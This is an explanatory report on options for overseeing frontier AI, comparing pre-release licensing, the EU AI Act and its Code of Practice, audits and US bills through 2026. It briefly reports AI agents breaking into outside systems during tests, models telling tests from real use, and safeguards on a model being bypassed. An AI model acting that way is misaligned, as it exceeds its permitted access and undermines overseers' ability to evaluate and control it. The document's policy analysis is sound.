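# Regulating Large AI Models or Auditing Them: The Options for AI Oversight

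## What is being overseen, and what oversight consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Oversight of frontier AI means the arrangements through which people outside those companies learn how dangerous the models are and act on what they learn. Some governments want public agencies to write binding rules and check the models themselves. Others would leave the checking to independent auditors, make companies publish their safety practices, or accept voluntary promises and rely on lawsuits if those fail.

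### How a frontier model comes about

Developers build a model in overlapping stages, and an outsider would see something different at each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, lists six stages, starting with collecting and cleaning data from across the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, developers feed the data to the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

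Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have used it to decide which models a law covers because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. At that stage an authority has little to test, but it can ask who plans a large training run, which chips they will use, and how they will protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run it.

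In post-training, developers adjust the model with examples and rewards, testing it between rounds until the results satisfy them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do (such as find a security hole in software) or tends to do (such as deceive its user). Outsiders can run their own evaluations at this stage or review the developer's results. Two government bodies already test some models before release: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) credits the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

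Engineers next connect the model to filters, web access and other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. The company can then use the system internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using models to do AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models and maintain the infrastructure that supports this work. A faulty model used in these ways could skew safety research, introduce exploitable flaws into code or corrupt the training data of later models.

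This internal use is the least visible to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the problem to rules modelled on product law, where duties begin when goods reach the market. Internal use produces hardly any of the signals that a public release gives customers and lawmakers. Some rules do cover it, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to file quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

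Release is the obvious point for a check, because a product on sale is easy to find. Most frontier models are released through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can later restrict or cut off access. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall it. A check can prevent the distribution of an open-weight model only if it happens before release.

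Models that stay under their developer's control keep changing after release. Developers fine-tune them and attach new tools without repeating the pre-training. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's good-faith conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to combine periodic deep reviews with fresh checks after each major release or serious incident.

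### The three jobs

Any oversight regime needs someone to set a standard, someone to check whether the company meets it, and a consequence if the company does not.

Company accounts show the split clearly, because different people do each job. In the United States, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules. A company's managers prepare the accounts, and an outside accounting firm, which the company hires and pays, checks them against the rules and signs an opinion. If the accounts turn out to be false, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, can take the company to court, and investors can sue it or sell their shares. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

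AI has no equivalent of the accounting rulebook. The nearest thing is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Each company writes its own, so an overseer can check both the developer's conduct and the framework itself. A compliance audit checks whether the developer does what its framework, or the law, requires. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it fully. A company that promised to test its models once a year, and did so, would pass a compliance audit, but a reviewer might still find the promise too weak.

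Lawmakers also define "severe" differently. US state laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or of damage above a stated sum. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and commitments. It finds that most current state texts set the threshold at 50 deaths and one bill sets it at 100, while all of them set the damage threshold at $1 billion. The EU's rules also cover harms that none of the state laws count, such as violations of fundamental rights.

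An audit is a check by a party outside the developer, against a stated standard, that ends in a written finding. An evaluation can be part of an audit but cannot replace one, because it only measures what a model does. If UK AISI reports that a model breaks into a simulated network in three runs out of ten, that result counts as a pass or a fail only once someone has decided how many successful runs are too many.

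What follows from a failed check ranges from nothing at all to a blocked release, with bad publicity, fines and lawsuits in between.

Regulation and audits are compatible once these jobs are separated. An audit is one way of doing the checking. Regulation usually means that a public body sets the standard or imposes the consequence, and a law can leave the checking to private firms, as Illinois has done by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit, in turn, takes its standard from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, write that it "complements internal safety practices and external regulation" and does not replace them. Even licensing, the most demanding form of regulation, leaves open who inspects. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get approval before release and have private verification organisations do the testing. The SAFE AI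 Act, a House draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should do each job and how strongly the results should be enforced.

### From licensing to disclosure and back

In 2023, much of the discussion of AI oversight was about licensing. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a national or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted in PBS's *Watch live OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made a licensing regime the first of five pillars in a framework for legislation. Their licensing body would also carry out the audits, according to *Oversight of AI* by the law firm Crowell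 & Moring.

President Joe Biden chose something milder. He signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, had to give the Commerce Department several kinds of information:

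- their current and planned training runs, and the security around them
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Until the department wrote its own definitions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters too. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

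The order covered only part of oversight. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency within the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team testing, and developers tested their own models. The reporting section required no licence or approval, and the only consequence it attached to a bad result was that the government would know about it. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Within days he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it, in an order published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025).

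As the federal government withdrew, the states took over and turned to disclosure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed the motto "trust but verify". It argued that the industry was too opaque for policymakers to judge it well, and recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

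CSIS found that California's legislators added a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but later removed it, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The two states' disclosure laws were therefore partly a considered first step and partly what remained after bargaining. The EU AI Act imposed binding duties on developers, with the European Commission's AI Office as supervisor.

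Mandatory checks returned to the US agenda in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and White House officials briefly explored government review of new models before release. Trump settled for a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. Two days later House members of both parties released a draft bill that would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

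In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. A bill to give the government shutdown powers followed within two days (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). By September OpenAI supported compulsory independent audits, and it had joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that in early December the White House gave developers until the end of the month to hire the external auditors. They count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

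None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

### The six positions

Six positions have come out of this history. Their supporters sometimes combine them, as the MONITOR Act does with licensing and private verifiers.

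- Government approval before release: a developer should have to convince a public authority that a model is safe enough before anyone outside the company can use it.
- Binding duties under a public regulator: developers should be free to release models without asking first, but the law should tell them how to manage the risks and a regulator should be able to investigate and fine them.
- Mandatory disclosure first: developers should have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so that governments know enough to decide what further rules they need.
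- Mandatory independent audits: the law should make developers submit to outside auditors with access to confidential information.
- Licensed private verifiers: the government should authorise and supervise private bodies, and those bodies should do the detailed work of checking developers.
- Voluntary commitments, liability and insurance: companies should set their own safety commitments, while courts and insurers make carelessness expensive.

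## The case for government approval before release

Developers in the United States now decide when a frontier model is ready for release. A law could take that decision away from them through pre-release review, in which an agency checks each model before the public can use it, or through licensing, in which a developer needs a permit for one model or for its whole business. The authority could withdraw the permit if the developer broke its conditions.

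### Why supporters want the check to come first

The case for approval before release starts with the risk of irreversible harm. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of them staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the most capable models need special rules. A model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, and safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. These abilities can also spread, because thieves can steal a model, rivals can copy it and developers can publish it. If a regulator waited for the first disaster, many people would already have the model. The paper calls for government-backed safety standards and discusses licensing as one way to enforce them.

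Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, now makes a similar case in Congress. He says in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that government staff should test new models for national security purposes and then tell the developer either "This is OK" or "Make these changes". His claim is easier to defend because it is limited to national security, where a fine imposed after a model has helped someone release a pathogen would not undo the harm.

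Supporters also object to companies judging their own products. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter (ARI, 2026), they ask Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and call for more examination of models before deployment. The signatories accept that the companies' voluntary promises of openness are progress, but note that the companies decide how much to disclose.

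Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Mythos can be read as evidence for either side, since the company found a danger and acted on it without a law. Gottheimer responds that good actors will cooperate but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that the public should not have to depend on who happens to run a company. Competition strengthens the case for a rule, because a company that delays a launch alone loses customers to its rivals, and a rule that binds them all reduces that disadvantage.

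Private auditors can see only what a contract or statute entitles them to see, and they cannot stop a launch by themselves. Gottheimer said in Washington on 17 November that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Some of his allies would divide the work between government and outside testers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats who thought that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a third party could test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

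### The American AI Security Act, step by step

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill is narrower than a general licence. It would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

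Before releasing a covered model for the first time or deploying a substantially modified version, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. NSA staff would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Loss of control is not among the listed risks, but Gottheimer and Lawler address it in a separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop national standards for controlling AI agents.

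The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the agency recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before deploying the model. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway, MeriTalk reports.

That last provision matters because an overstretched agency could otherwise let a dangerous model through by running out of time. American drug law once had this weakness. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept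 declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still holding it up in late 1961 when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency's positive approval for new drugs.

An NSA reviewer with an unanswered question on the sixtieth day would need a way to extend the review, as Kelsey had. The Commerce Department could perhaps provide one by defining what counts as a complete submission. Without one, the deadline protects developers from endless delay but puts the public at risk when a review is slow. The bill also gives the government more of the work than drug law does. A drug company must produce evidence that its product is safe, whereas the NSA would have to find the problem itself, starting from the developer's test results.

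The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Gottheimer will probably have to introduce his again. The new Congress will be friendlier, with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But a bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). President Trump has not indicated that he would sign a compulsory review into law, and even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours binding rules, thinks that would be "pretty hard to achieve" at today's level of concern.

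### What the government does without a licensing law

In the spring, while White House officials were exploring a review of their own, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett described a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", as quoted by CSIS. The executive order of 2 June provided only for the voluntary 30-day access.

The order does set up a process that a compulsory regime could use. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for identifying which models count as covered, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The consultancy ML Strategies adds that the thresholds concern cybersecurity capabilities. The order and Gottheimer's bill both use a 30-day period and involve much the same agencies. The bill would also cover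 weapons, make submission compulsory and require the developer to act on the result.

CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary too. In May the agency signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models' capabilities and national security implications before public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta was not among the five. Hatheway doubts that this amounts to oversight, because the reviews carry no binding consequences and CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That is too dismissive of the testing, which Brundage and colleagues credit with finding safety problems. The harder case, in which a developer refuses access or rejects the findings, has not yet arisen under these agreements.

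Officials have nevertheless stopped a model once, using export law. On 12 June the government issued a directive that barred non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. According to a fuller account on a small news site, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department acted after researchers reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. Two weeks later the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the controls on one of the models, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

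If Mills has the dates right, the government took two commercial models out of general use for 18 days without a licensing statute, a published standard or a formal review. An opponent of licensing could say that Washington already has the power it needs. A supporter could reply that the government used that power after release, on short notice, under a law written to control exports. A review before release might have caught the weakness, and it would at least have given Anthropic a procedure it could plan for.

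### California's SB 1047 and a Senate bill from 2024

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a California bill, was the most prominent earlier attempt to put duties on developers before release. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and it could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

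Under the bill, no agency had to clear a model, though critics often described it as a licensing scheme. The developer made the judgment itself and answered for it afterwards. The bill reached further than its successors in other respects. CSIS notes that it also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, and counts the shutdown requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions.

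Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after strong opposition from the industry. In his veto message he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is about compute thresholds. A review that selected models by tested ability, as the June order does for cybersecurity, would avoid much of this objection, but officials would have to test a model before they knew whether the law covered it.

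In December 2024, a group of senators took a more direct approach with the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill, now defunct, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Congress). The office would have evaluated models for national security risks, and the bill would have prohibited developers from deploying risky ones, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

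CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded from this record that the heaviest approaches had failed to win much support and that support for a shutdown requirement had faded. The second conclusion is now out of date because of the summer's incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed the Hugging Face breach, would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Mills reports that Newsom himself ordered officials on 18 September to explore a kill switch.

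### The missing standard

Supporters of approval often compare AI models to medicines, though the comparison is weaker than it looks. Drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework that the FDA sets, and Hatheway asks why AI companies should face less. In a clinical trial, researchers give one group of patients the drug and another a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the groups on an outcome they chose in advance. The FDA can refuse approval based on the result. An AI regulator would have no such result for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can run a trial that measures how often a model leads to one.

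In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Ezell found that drug approval was a poor model for AI regulation in several ways. The regulated product is hard to define because developers keep altering models and other firms build on them. The harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them sensible probabilities. Models can also harm people who never used them, whereas a drug mainly harms the person who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell still thought governments might learn enough from lighter regulation and better testing to make approval workable later.

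One reply is that the NSA would only have to test for specific abilities, not certify that a model was safe in general. It could test, for example, whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, a subject its staff know a great deal about. Narrower tests are easier, but somebody must still decide how much ability is too much. If the government keeps its thresholds classified, as under the June order, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose them well.

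Others want the government to write the missing standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes public hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would publish the levels within six months. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee in January, also wants NIST to set standards, with continuous testing by the government and third parties. Her framework has no legislative text yet, and Roll Call reports that its enforcement mechanism is undecided.

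Six months looks optimistic, because tests before release still do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. A biosafety level can rest on long experience of how a pathogen infects people. Supporters can fairly answer that drug regulation also began before the science was mature. The 1938 law required evidence that a drug was safe, but Congress did not require well-controlled studies showing that it worked until 1962. Still, early drug reviewers could recognise a poison. The case for requiring approval now is strongest where NSA testers can similarly recognise a danger, in cyberattacks and perhaps in weapons.

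### Delay and market power

Under Gottheimer's bill, the longest review would last 60 days, plus whatever time the developer needed to make the changes, which is short compared with the years a new drug takes. The burden comes from repetition, because every substantial modification would start a new review. A developer that made one every three months would have a version under review for between a third and two thirds of the year. Much therefore depends on how officials interpret "substantial". A broad reading could delay urgent fixes as well as new abilities, while a narrow one could let a developer add a dangerous ability in small steps.

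Delay also harms security. Companies can use a model to find and fix software flaws, and the country gains nothing if American defenders must wait for one while a rival's attackers do not. An American review cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would only bar such models from federal devices and purchases.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raised a related objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that as training becomes cheaper and knowledge spreads, licensing a few firms cannot keep capable models away from people who would misuse them, and would mainly protect those firms from competition. If much of the economy then relied on the same few models, one flaw could cause widespread harm at once. They preferred to strengthen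 defences against particular harms, such as disinformation or attacks on software.

The argument that capabilities spread is a strong objection to the claim that approval can contain a capability permanently, but a weaker one to the claim that approval gives defenders time. If a dangerous capability takes a year to reach cheap, freely available models, defenders with early access have a year to repair software. The value of a review depends largely on how long that gap lasts, which is an empirical question.

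The danger to competition depends on how the law is designed. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a law limited to those models would not affect most start-ups. But the five companies with CAISI agreements already know how to work with government testers, and a newcomer crossing the threshold would have to learn while its rivals sold products. Established companies could also shape the test. In May the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design the review, which Hatheway criticised because the companies under review would help to write its terms.

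### Decisions under political pressure

A government that can block the release of AI models can use that power to screen for dissent as well as for dangerous instructions. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and their output must uphold "core socialist values".

American law gives companies more protection, but the worry is still plausible. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate its chief executive, and House Democrats opened a probe into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family had influenced his handling of a suspected chip smuggler, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department would write the regulations under Gottheimer's bill. The government is also a customer, so officials may have reasons to hurry a model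 through as well as to hold one back. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million.

The framework addresses this by confining examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions. Gottheimer's short list of dangers also limits the review, and his deadline prevents an agency from stalling a company indefinitely. Neither proposal stops an official from demanding an unjustified change during the review. A developer would need written reasons and a way to appeal, and both are difficult to provide when the evidence is classified. Hatheway would have independent institutes at universities and nonprofits do the testing and publish the results. That would reduce political influence, but the institutes could not compel access or block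 a launch unless a law gave them the power.

### Danger before any release

A check at release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that a company is still testing or using internally. OpenAI had not released the model whose test led to the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast. A rule that applied only at launch would have given the NSA nothing to review, because no launch was pending. Gottheimer's bill might cover such a case if the Commerce Department counted internal use as "deployment", but it would still miss a model that escaped during training or testing.

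Some supporters already propose earlier checks. The coalition that signed the ARI letter wants examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, like the SAFE AI Act, would place government staff inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. They would review safeguards while engineers are still building the models. Inspectors on site could have questioned the conditions of OpenAI's test before it ran. They would also see far more of a company's trade secrets, for far longer, than a 30-day review requires. Companies and legislators who accept a check on finished products may therefore refuse on-site inspectors.

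## The case for binding duties policed by a public regulator: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out how developers must manage a model's risks before release and while the model is on sale. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Act does not require approval before release.

An approval covers a model as it was on one day, while legal duties continue as the developer retrains the model and connects it to new tools. The developer, rather than the government, has to show that the risk is acceptable. Regulators can then concentrate on doubtful cases, and safe models do not have to wait for approval. The law also binds every company that sells in Europe, whatever its rivals do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will sell products they have not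 tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### Basic duties and heavier ones

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 puts four duties on developers that place such a model on the EU market. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

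Systemic risk is the risk that comes with the most capable models because of their reach or their foreseeable effects on health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes it above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. For these models, Article 55 adds four heavier duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour
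- assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. CSIS calls them "broadly worded" and explains that lawmakers left the detail to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

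### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the basic duties. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Its central rule is that a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

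A developer that follows the chapter starts with a safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has such a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy. The framework divides each risk into measurable tiers, based on what the model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw by itself. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so that the company has planned for that tier before the model reaches it.

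The developer runs light tests throughout the model's life and a full assessment before release. Every assessment must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risks the developer identifies. The developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and adds a safety margin because its tests may have understated the model's abilities or users may bypass the safeguards. If the risk is still too high, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the model again.

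The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. The report justifies the decision to release the model and describes the conditions that would invalidate that justification. It also contains the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use the samples to judge whether a low score means that the model could not do a task or that the testers made little effort to get it to do so. For its most capable models, the developer generally updates the report at least every six months.

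The developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within fifteen. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The Code therefore gives the AI Office material to check whether the developer followed its own framework, as in a compliance audit, and whether the developer's reasons for accepting the risk are good enough, as in an adequacy review.

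### Signing the Code, or refusing

Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to demonstrate that it meets the Act's duties, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. But the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act. The Act gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised European standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request.

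A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties, but it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Commission text reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering.

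Refusing to sign the Code may bring more work than signing it. A signatory can answer the AI Office's questions by citing the Code, while a non-signatory has to explain its own method and persuade officials that it is as good. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Officials will probably judge other methods against that chapter, which puts pressure on developers to follow the Code even though signing is voluntary.

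### When outsiders must test a model

The Act requires evaluations but does not require outsiders to carry them out. The Code also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model alongside their own staff, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. These evaluators must get adequate access, for example to the model's internal computations and to a version with the fewest safeguards, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

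A developer can skip outside evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. In either case, it must justify the decision in the Model Report.

Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The companies are right about the wording of the Act, but they can decline to sign the Code and propose another way to comply. Bengio's argument is stronger on substance because, under the Code, the developer sets the risk tiers, chooses most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. Without an outside evaluator, nobody independent has to examine the model before release.

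The exceptions weaken that protection. A developer partly controls whether it finds an evaluator, since it decides how early to start looking. The "similarly safe" exception matters more because a model that qualifies also escapes the duties to publish a summary of its Model Report and to give independent researchers free access after release. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. Two models with similar scores may still behave differently when they have tools and several hours to work, and outside testers might have noticed the difference.

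Outside testing also has hazards. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests that were supposed to run in a simulation. An error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the model with real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

The first draft of the Code mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester before release, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. In the final version, the AI Office receives the results and has to use its powers under the Act if it wants to test a model itself.

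### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can now start by requesting a developer's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance, under Article 91. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

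Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets a lower bar for withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". However, a company would probably go to court if the Commission demanded a withdrawal without having evaluated the model.

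A withdrawal would do little about an open-weight model that people have already copied, so the Commission would have to rely on fines.

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, and also for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. It must first present its preliminary findings and hear the company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

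### What the AI Office has done so far

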